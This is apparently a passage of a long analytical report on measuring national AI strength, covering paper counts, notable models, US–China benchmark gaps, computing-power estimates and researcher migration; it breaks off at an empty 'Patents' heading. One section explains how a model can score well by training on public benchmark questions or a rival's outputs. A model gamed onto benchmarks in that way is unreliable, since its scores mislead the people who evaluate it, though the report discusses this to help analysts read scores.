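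Citations are a more awkward condition, because a country can gain notable models just by having highly cited papers. The outcome then partly depends on the thing under test. Epoch AI also states the threshold inconsistently, giving it as 1,000 citations on its summary page. This dependence is probably a small problem for 2025, because few models collect thousands of citations within months of release. It matters more in comparisons that go back ten or fifteen years.

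The list may also understate China. When Epoch AI studied the computing power behind Chinese models, it dropped the notability requirement, because those models "have been less likely to be notable historically". Perhaps they were weaker, or received less of the attention and benchmarking that make a model count as notable.

#### Which country gets a model

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A model with authors in three countries can therefore count three times, as a paper does under whole counting. Epoch AI records the country of the organisation that developed the model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses the location of the primary organisation, which avoids double counting but gives no credit to the countries of junior partners.

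How models are assigned to countries matters most for Britain. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, and Google made 12 notable models in 2025, but Stanford HAI's chart lists only one for the United Kingdom. In practice, the chart seems to assign models to the parent company's country, since some of those 12 models surely had authors in London. Crediting them to both countries would leave the American total at 50 and could raise the British total to about a dozen, ahead of every country except the United States and China.

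### Papers and models compared

The table shows the 2025 models next to each place's share of the 2024 AI papers with a known country. The last column estimates how many papers each place published by multiplying its share by the world total of about 258,000.

| | Share of AI papers, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 | Models per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.0% | 50 | 16 |
| China | 29.2% | 30 | 4 |
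| South Korea | Not listed separately | 5 | |
| Europe | 18.2% | 2 | 0.4 |
| India | 12.4% | Not listed | |

The United States produced about four times as many notable models per paper as China and nearly 40 times as many as Europe. Weak papers can't explain Europe's low ratio, because Europe received more AI citations than the United States in 2024.

India published slightly more AI papers than the United States but doesn't appear in the chart of models. India may still have made some, since Stanford HAI charts only selected places. The seven places in the chart have 89 credits in total, while the full list for 2025 has 95 models, so at least six models came from somewhere else or have no recorded country.

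South Korea shows the opposite pattern to India. It ranks third for models, but Stanford HAI's chart of publication shares groups it under "rest of the world", and it is not among the ten places charted for the 100 most-cited papers. Its third place depends on one industrial group, whose laboratory, LG AI Research, released four of the country's five models. Without those, South Korea would have tied with Canada, France and the United Kingdom at one model each in 2025.

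India could rise just as quickly. At a summit in February 2026, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI introduced two language models trained entirely in India, and a second developer, BharatGen, introduced another, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). If Epoch's staff judge all three notable, India will go from being absent to possibly ranking third or fourth without any change in its research output.

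### Why universities' papers don't predict companies' models

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Universities made one alone and five with companies, and other organisations made two. Most AI papers, however, come from universities (68.1%), while 11.5% come from companies.

The figure of 87 overstates how separate industry and academia are. Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each, so the figures leave out a university that supplied a fifth of the team. Tsinghua University appears on four models from 2025 and the University of Illinois on three. Still, four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) made 43 notable models, compared with 50 for the whole country. The model count depends mostly on what a few boards decide to fund, unlike the paper count, which comes mostly from what tens of thousands of researchers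 decide to write up.

### Companies' retreat from publishing

For about a decade, big technology companies hired academics with a promise that they could keep publishing. By February 2024, the leading AI firms were asking staff to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop writing papers, Semafor reported. Google DeepMind later put a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 Transformer paper, which describes the design behind today's language models, including those of Google's competitors. The trend has continued, and Bratton writes in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that frontier companies are publishing less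 research as they race each other.

Two studies suggest that industry's presence in published AI research has declined since a peak around 2020. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020 and then shrank by 14%, which would leave it above 9%. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They found that the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since.

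A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer papers. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a company with a steady output would have lost share every year. The research companies don't publish probably matters more than how many papers they write. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the industry papers still appearing may be essentially academic research, with code that no longer gives anyone a commercial advantage. That would explain why industry papers have documented their methods more thoroughly than academic ones since 2018, because the work companies keep secret would not be in the sample.

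The newer companies publish very few papers or preprints. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a China Science Daily report, describes a study in which the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and his team examined all 317 private AI companies valued above $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. The team counted papers and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked for the company, and more than half the companies had none. OpenAI received almost 40% of all the citations in the data, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The study left out giants such as Google, as well as the blog posts and technical reports where many of these companies now announce their results.

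Together, these companies produced one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025, or about 260 papers if the total matched the AI Index's figure for 2024. Had they published ten times as many, all counted as American, the US total would have risen by less than 8%, enough to pass India's but still far below China's. Companies' secrecy therefore has little effect on a publication count, because the count gives their work almost no weight.

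Secrecy especially distorts measures based on the most important papers. Industry's share of the 100 most-cited papers has shrunk while its share of notable models has grown, so a country can lose places on that list because its best laboratories have stopped publishing details of their work.

Other documents don't fill the gap either. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and released it as open source for four. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an index that scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed the criteria. Meta, which published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, fell from 60 to 31. The secrecy isn't only American. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's most important developers, scored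 in the bottom half even though anyone can download their models. Disclosure doesn't track output either. IBM scored 95 but is not among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025, while xAI scored 14 and made five notable models.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what external evaluators could release about their systems, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report covered in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

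### Whether papers rise before models do

Paper counts could still be a leading indicator of a country's ability to build advanced AI. Universities train the people companies hire, so a country's paper count might rise some years before its output of advanced models does.

China drew level with the United States in AI papers around 2016 and 2017, according to OECD figures, but in 2023 it still had only 15 notable models to America's 61. By 2025 it had 30 to America's 50. These counts come from different editions of Epoch's list, which changes as its staff add older models, but the rise from a quarter of the American total to three fifths is too large to be explained by those revisions.

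Europe's paper counts have not tracked its ability to build advanced AI. The 27 countries now in the EU wrote 29.5% of the world's AI papers in 2000, but a quarter of a century later Stanford HAI's chart shows only one notable model from any of them, a French one. Europe may well have trained researchers whom American companies then hired, in which case paper counts predict where researchers train but not where they build AI.

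China's rise in papers and its later rise in models could also share a cause. More public and private spending on computing would produce more of both, with papers coming first because they are quicker and cheaper to make. In that case, raising the number of papers by other means, such as bonuses or writing tools, wouldn't lead to more models.

People who call papers a leading indicator rarely say in advance how long the lag should be, and without a stated lag their prediction can't be proved wrong. An analyst in 2017 who expected models to follow papers by five years would have wrongly predicted that China would catch up in 2022. With a ten-year lag, the prediction would be for 2027 and remains open.

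A proper test would compare each country's change in notable models with its change in papers one to ten years earlier, across many countries, and control for investment and computing power. The data can hardly support such a test. Four of the seven places on the 2025 chart have one model each, so a single company's release schedule could determine the result.

#### Chips and aircraft engines

In other technologies, a country can lead in research for a long time without leading in production. ASPI's 2024 update moved China into first place for high-impact research on designing and making advanced chips. Yet one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. China also leads research on aircraft engines but still buys foreign engines for its own airliner.

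Papers can be a weak guide to what a country can build, though Chinese factories may yet catch up with Chinese laboratories. Making a chip or a turbine depends on process knowledge, specialised suppliers and years of correcting faults on a production line, little of which appears in journals. In AI, a good paper with its code used to be close to a recipe that a capable group elsewhere could follow. As companies withhold code and training details, AI is becoming more like chips, and the link between published research and the ability to build is likely to weaken further. Papers from AI agents and paper mills will weaken it too, because producing them trains few of the people whom companies might hire.

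### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would question whether the ability to build advanced AI is the right measure of national AI strength, as well as whether paper counts track it. His *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce things new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. Debates about national power mostly concern innovation, but he thinks diffusion deserves more weight.

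Suppose a technology raises the output of every firm that uses it by 10%. The country that invents it gains 0.5% if only a twentieth of its economy adopts the technology, while a country that copies it and spreads it through two fifths of its economy gains 4%. Ding (2024) argues that, for a technology as general as electricity, such differences in productivity have decided which great powers rose. His paper, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, gives the late nineteenth-century United States as an example of a country that trailed Europe in science but was good at adoption, and the post-war Soviet Union as the opposite. It places China nearer the Soviet case, with a "diffusion deficit" that its research output hides.

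In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) said that his argument has less bearing on other ways countries draw influence from science, such as prestige, where measures centred on innovation may be the right ones. The same reservation seems to apply when the concern is which country will first build a particular dangerous system, since slow adoption at home wouldn't stop a country from building it.

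Some readers think Jeffrey Ding's theory leaves too much out. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner titled his contribution "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Politics does look hard to exclude from AI, because a government can cut off another country's access to chips or models, however well that country's engineers would have used them. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*, an interview with Ding, also raises the possibility that China's enthusiasm for open-source AI is closing the diffusion gap.

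If Ding is right that diffusion matters most, the mismatch between papers and notable models matters less than it appears to, because neither measures diffusion. His view also gives some value to papers written with foreign AI agents, since they show adoption. But they are limited evidence of diffusion, because they cover only researchers, a small profession with an unusually strong reason to produce text.

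### What a count can still show

Paper counts work best for large differences and long periods. China's lead over the United States remains after every plausible correction, so China has the larger base of AI research. India's lead over the United States is far too small to support a similar conclusion.

Long-term trends are similarly reliable. The number of AI papers published worldwide rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, and chatbots can't account for any of the growth before the end of 2022. A change in a country's share between 2013 and 2022 is therefore worth taking seriously, but a change of one or two percentage points since then may be an artifact of the database.

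Counts can also show what a country specialises in. A country's specialisation score for a topic is the share of its AI papers on that topic divided by the world's share. Stanford HAI labels about 5,000 of the 258,000 AI papers of 2024 as robotics, or 1.9%. If a country publishes 10,000 AI papers and 400 are about robotics, its share is 4% and its score is about 2.1, or roughly twice the usual emphasis. If writing tools then raise its output by half in every topic, it has 600 robotics papers out of 15,000, which is still 4%. Inflation won't be entirely even across topics, though, because it is easier to produce extra papers on a topic with public datasets and ready-made software than on one that needs a working robot. A high score for a topic that requires equipment is therefore better evidence of specialisation than a high score for one that requires only a laptop.

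Joint papers show which countries' researchers work together, while a list of models doesn't if each model belongs to a single company. Paper mills sell authorship of the same paper to buyers in several countries, so a sudden rise in joint papers between countries with no obvious scientific ties deserves suspicion. A fall is harder to fake. If American and Chinese researchers wrote fewer papers together each year while both countries' totals rose, the decline would reflect a real change in how they work, provided the database still recorded their affiliations.

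## Model performance and computing power as measures of national strength

Most estimates made in 2026 put China's best AI models between four and eight months behind America's. Estimates of computing power vary much more, and one official Chinese figure puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity above America's. Model performance and computing power both reflect what a country can build more closely than paper counts do, so they do well on the first of the four tests, whether an indicator tracks AI ability. They do less well on the other three, which cover inflation, credit and completeness.

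### How testers turn scores into months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scores models with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then finds the ability scores and task difficulties that best fit the results. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 35 models, and gave equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the published scale, a model with score *m* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

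p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − m) / 400))

so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

A gap in months is the delay before one country's best model reaches a score that another country's best model had already reached. It is hard to measure because companies release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, describes three ways to estimate it. An analyst can date the gap from the leading country's model that scores just below the lagging model, which overestimates the gap, or from the one that scores just above, which underestimates it.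 The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them. CAISI also fits trend lines.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's data. That put it between GPT-5, which scored 150.00 on its release in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 that November.

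| Starting point for the gap | Date | Kimi K2.6's delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, just below it | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| A straight line between the two American models | About 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, just above it | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |

Another method converts the gap in points into months. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the highest American score was 157.73, from GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scored 6.13 points lower, which equals 5.3 months of progress at that rate. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, and the gap grew to 6.6 months although Kimi K2.6 had not changed.

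The scores are uncertain too. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.44 to 159.28, wide enough to include both an eight-month lag and no lag. The American models have intervals of similar width, and some of the errors are probably correlated, so the gap is less uncertain than that range suggests. Scores also change when Epoch updates the index. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in one version of the data and trailed it by 0.3 in a later one.

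### Why the 2026 estimates differ

The best-known figure comes from Lynch (2026), *Inside the AI Index*, which puts Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. Other sources have since published both larger and smaller gaps.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Best American and best Chinese | 2.7% |
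| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | American and Chinese | 6% |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
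| China Daily | October 2026 | American and Chinese | About 3% |

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Comparing them with closed models is a fair way to compare China with the United States only while the best open models are Chinese, as they were in 2026. For China, Epoch AI reports an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag for open models depends on its method, because the average gap of 8 points it reports would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

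The percentages are harder to interpret than the months. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is 37% below GPT-5.5's. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K2.6's is 4% below GPT-5.5's. Most of that difference comes from the scales rather than the two Chinese models, because both scales have an arbitrary zero. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the 37% gap would shrink to 20%, but every model's odds on every task would stay the same.

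Earlier editions of the AI Index measured the gap with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) quotes the Index's figures of 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. If the 2.7% continues that series, the American lead grew slightly over the following year. A model with 1,500 points and a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points ahead, and on this kind of scale voters would prefer its answer only about 56% of the time. The Arena measures which answers people like, which depends partly on tone and layout, and many people asking ordinary questions can't tell two very good models apart.

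*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. Stanford HAI reported a gap of 2.7% during those 12 months, so the two estimates clearly use different scales. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record". That can be a record only within one series, since the AI Index had already published a smaller figure.

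Testers may also have an interest in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes CAISI as probably having a political agenda. For 2026, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists a series of evaluations of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But CAISI chose its benchmarks for the DeepSeek test before it had results, and it publishes the score on each one, which makes bias harder to hide than it would be in a percentage without a published method.

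### How a performance score can mislead

#### Training on the test

A model can score well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions. The easiest way to fake progress is to allow or arrange this. One of the mathematics benchmarks that CAISI uses has only 30 problems, so memorising the answers to six that it would otherwise have failed raises a model's score by 20 percentage points.

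On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed level with American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. The larger gap on the private test is consistent with V4 Pro having been trained on some public questions, but it doesn't prove it. PortBench requires a model to rewrite whole programs in another language, and V4 Pro may just be worse at that.

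CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar difference. Z.ai, a Beijing company, placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

#### Saturated tests

A test that is too easy makes the gap between two models look small. By the formula above, GPT-5.5's 14-fold advantage in odds over DeepSeek V4 Pro amounts to 43 percentage points on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, but less than three points on a task it solves 97% of the time.

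CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, show this clearly.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions, average | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | 41.7% | 80.1% |
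| ExploitBench, attacking a browser component | 21.4% | 57.2% |

On mathematics alone, China would appear to have caught up. Prompt wording affected mathematics scores more than the choice of model did, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Models also differ in their performance on long tasks. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 465*, reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on 70 narrow cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on exercises that require a model to carry out a whole multi-step attack.

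#### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The resulting model gains a real ability to solve the tasks, but when the stronger model is a rival's, the new model's score reflects the rival's research as well as the home country's. Crediting Brazil for papers that an American company's agent wrote creates a similar problem.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That seems plausible, since copying a stronger model's answers may not teach the skill of working through a long problem.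 Limited computing power could also produce this pattern.

A company that relies on distillation can get close to its rival but not pass it, because it has to wait for the rival's model before copying it. A forecaster who extends a shrinking gap to zero and beyond therefore assumes that the follower has other sources of progress. American companies could also cut off access to their models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, for reasons that include a crackdown on distillation, export controls and the state of China's own chips.

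#### Models that companies don't release

Public rankings leave out models that only a few people can use. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to build cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5, the best generally available American model in CAISI's July assessment, led GLM-5.2 by 19 points, while Mythos Preview led GLM-5.2 by 36. A ranking of public models would have missed nearly half of the American lead on that test. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 also came from an unreleased model.

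Withholding models makes a country look weaker than it is. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but several publish the weights of their best ones, which makes China's ability easier to see. If safety concerns lead American companies to hold back more models, the measured gap between the two countries could close even if the actual gap is growing.

The advantage may not last long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they had little reason to exaggerate how quickly a rival had caught up.

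#### Which country gets the credit

Model performance is easier to assign to a country than papers are, because one company usually builds a model. Google DeepMind in London is again the exception. One of Epoch AI's data files credits Gemini 3 Pro to both the United States and the United Kingdom, but a later file credits it to the United States alone, which leaves Britain with no frontier model.

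A forecaster should ask who chose the tests, whether the developer could have seen the questions, and whether the comparison includes unreleased models. It is safest to follow one tester's estimates of the gap over time, provided the method stays the same. Comparing CAISI's April estimate of eight months with Epoch's four would suggest a large change where there may have been none.

### How analysts estimate computing power

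Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. A chip twice as fast counts as two. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for such comparisons, so a million perform about 10²¹ a second, or one zettaFLOPS.

The world's AI computing capacity was about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia chips provided more than 60% of it. Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest, and the Chinese company Huawei had a small but growing share.

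Nobody counts the chips directly. Analysts combine three kinds of evidence:

- **Sales.** If Nvidia earns $30 billion from a chip with an average price of $30,000, it has sold a million. If the real average price was $25,000, it has sold 1.2 million, so a modest error about price becomes an error of 20% in the count.
- **Power.** An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling roughly doubles that. A data centre that draws 140 megawatts could therefore run about 100,000 of them.
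- **Disclosures.** Companies announce purchases and new sites, often before they have installed anything.

Two of these figures can be checked against each other. Lynch puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. Divided among 17.1 million H100-equivalents, that is about 1.7 kilowatts each, which is slightly above the rule of thumb but close enough to be reassuring. The agreement means less if the power estimate was based on the number of chips.

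H100-equivalents don't reflect how chips are connected or where they are located, which matters for building large models. A hundred thousand chips with fast connections at one site can train a single model together, while the same number scattered over a hundred sites would be hard to use that way, though they could still run models for users.

Computing power is also only loosely related to performance across individual models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher, 148.22 to 147.43, with about 1/86 as much computing. Epoch marks the Grok estimate as speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference. Later developers benefit from better methods and sometimes from rivals' outputs, so reaching a score second takes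 much less computing than reaching it first. Capacity is probably a better indicator of who can push the frontier, and of how many users a country's companies can serve, than of who can follow closely behind.

### China's claim to 39% of world capacity

In a 2024 white paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, put China's share of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity at about 39% and the United States' share at 31%. Qian and Liu cite this as evidence that China has an advantage in total AI computing capacity.

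The claim is very hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's figures on chip manufacturers. A 39% share of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be about 6.7 million H100-equivalents. Even if Huawei had supplied 5% of the world total, all of it to China, about 5.8 million would have had to come from other suppliers. Google and Amazon use most of their chips in their own data centres, so China would have needed more than half of everything Nvidia had made, although American export controls stopped Nvidia from selling China its best products. The white paper describes an earlier and smaller stock, but the controls date from October 2022, so the objection still applies, though less strongly.

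Qian and Liu don't explain how CAICT reached its figure. One possible cause is the number format used to count operations. A chip like the H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If two countries had identical stocks, but one reported in 8-bit operations and the other in 16-bit operations, the first would appear to have two thirds of the total. Counting planned capacity, or older chips no longer used for AI, would also raise a country's share.

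Chinese official sources disagree with one another. A researcher at the institute that compiles the government's AI index counts computing power among the country's weaknesses. A government has a reason to publish a high or low figure depending on whether it wants to show progress or get more investment.

### Why counting data centres doesn't help

The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Qian and Liu give a similar figure of 5,381 for the United States, 12 times their figure of about 449 for China. However, they put US computing capacity a fifth below China's.

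Counting data centres has the same main fault as counting papers, because each item counts equally whatever its size. If all 29.6 gigawatts of the world's AI data centre capacity were in the United States and spread evenly over its 5,427 data centres, each would have about 5.5 megawatts. A single one-gigawatt campus would equal more than 180 of them. The count also includes buildings that store company records or host websites and have no AI chips. An operator can raise the count without buying any chips by listing each hall on a campus as a separate data centre, much as a researcher can split one study into several papers.

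### Location, ownership and use

A chip can sit in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a laboratory in a third. Chinese laboratories, for example, have used Nvidia chips that they couldn't import by renting them in overseas data centres.

| Where the chips are | Who owns them | Who uses them | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American companies | American laboratories | 60 |
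| China | Chinese companies | Chinese laboratories | 20 |
| Southeast Asia | American companies | Chinese laboratories | 10 |
| Persian Gulf | Local companies | American laboratories | 10 |

China has 20% of the world's computing capacity by location or ownership and 30% by use. The United States has 60% by location and 70% by ownership or use. A Gulf state with 10% by location and ownership has 0% by use, although it could presumably cut off its American tenants' access.

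The computing power a country uses is the best guide to the models its laboratories can build this year, but ownership and location matter more in a conflict. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose to measure a country's AI power by the total zettaFLOPS available to it, and its "sovereignty" by the fraction it controls. They add counts of frontier models by generation to both measures. In the example, China would have 30 units of power and a sovereignty of two thirds. They compare rented computing with flying from another country's airfields, which works until the host refuses. They also point out that Iran has attacked data centres with drones, so a data centre's location matters regardless of who owns it.

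Their measures are deliberately rough, and they have not yet calculated them for any country because that would require rental contracts that cloud companies don't publish. The American government has begun to regulate remote access to computing power. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the rule works, China's share of computing power by use will fall, but its share by location won't change.

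Early evidence suggests that use is the measure of computing power to watch. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas. Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the rule, so the estimate should be treated with some caution. But a laboratory with enough chips at home would be unlikely to expect such a long delay.

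### What it costs to fake capacity

Computing power is the most expensive of these indicators to actually increase. Adding 1% to the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents takes 171,000 units, or about $5 billion at $30,000 each, while an agent-written paper costs a few dollars. Overstating the published figure costs nothing, because outsiders can't inspect most of the data centers. The figure can also be too low, since a company that uses smuggled chips will try to keep them out of any count.

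A forecaster should therefore prefer estimates based on manufacturers' sales to those based on government announcements, and should check whether the chips are installed, in use or only planned. The date of an estimate also matters, because at 3.3-fold growth a year, capacity rises by about 10% a month. A figure that is six months old understates the present total by about 45%, and comparing one country's capacity in December with another's in June would make two countries with equal capacity appear to differ by a factor of nearly two.

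## Researchers, patents, open models and adoption as measures of national strength

Computing power is hard to fake, but companies hide much of what they own. Researchers, patents, open software and adoption leave more public evidence. The same four tests apply to them: ability, inflation, credit and completeness.

### Researchers

A count of researchers should be a better measure of a country's AI ability than a count of publications, because the ability lies in the people companies hire. But analysts usually identify AI researchers through their published work.

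The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, more than four times as many as India, which came second with 50,460. Stanford HAI takes these figures from Zeki, a company that identifies people through their contributions to AI research, datasets or models. Zeki follows their careers through public profiles and records a move when the country of someone's job changes. Its data leave out China, so they can't be used to compare the United States with its main rival.

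The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, so about half of the fall came in one year. Stanford HAI's chart shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The American figure peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as the 12-month smoothing suggests, the 2025 flow adds about 310 people a year to a pool of 220,520, or 0.14%. Even the peak added less than 2% a year, so the fall will take years to change how many researchers the country has.

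The figure for the latest year is also the least reliable, because people often update their profiles months after changing jobs. Until they do, Zeki keeps them at their last known location. Suppose 100 people arrive and 40 leave, a net flow of 60. If only half of each group has updated a profile, the measured flow is 30. Late updates pull every country's most recent figure towards zero, so part of the 80% drop may disappear in later editions.

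Other analysts track researchers' moves between countries using papers alone. Their software groups papers by author and records a move when the country of an author's affiliation changes. Errors in affiliations can therefore create false moves. For example, the OpenAlex user whom the database wrongly placed at an Israeli institute would appear to have emigrated. Someone who buys a place on a paper may also be counted as a researcher.

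Tracing researchers' affiliations works better for a small group whose records an analyst can check. Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China. A measure of migration to America misses these researchers, although they helped build some of China's best models. Most of those who trained in the United States had returned to China.

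#### Where leading conference authors come from

Half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The figures come from The Economist, which looked up the education of almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 papers. Co-authors often come from the same place, so the sample is less informative than 4,000 people chosen independently. But even counting each paper as one observation, the margin of error is about four percentage points, far less than the 21-point rise.

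This method comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which used the location of a person's undergraduate university as a first guess at their country of origin. MacroPolo (2019) called the guess imperfect, because a researcher born in China who earned an undergraduate degree in the United States can count as American. Its early samples were also small. It estimated the origins of 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames from only 69 of them.

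Where researchers come from is a separate question from where they work. Counting by the first author's workplace, China had 2,152 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and the United States had 1,810, according to Economist figures cited by the bank MUFG. China's lead of 19% is much smaller than its lead in AI papers overall, where it has about 2.4 times as many as the United States. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among accepted authors, with Google second.

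Counting first authors is safer than counting all authors, since adding a name to a paper takes no effort. If 100 Chinese papers have eight authors each and 100 American papers have five, China supplies half of the papers but 62% of the authors.

A snapshot of conference authors also doesn't show who stays in a country. Carnegie Endowment (2025) checked where a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 had ended up. This is a good test of retention, but only for people who were already prominent in 2019.

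### Patents

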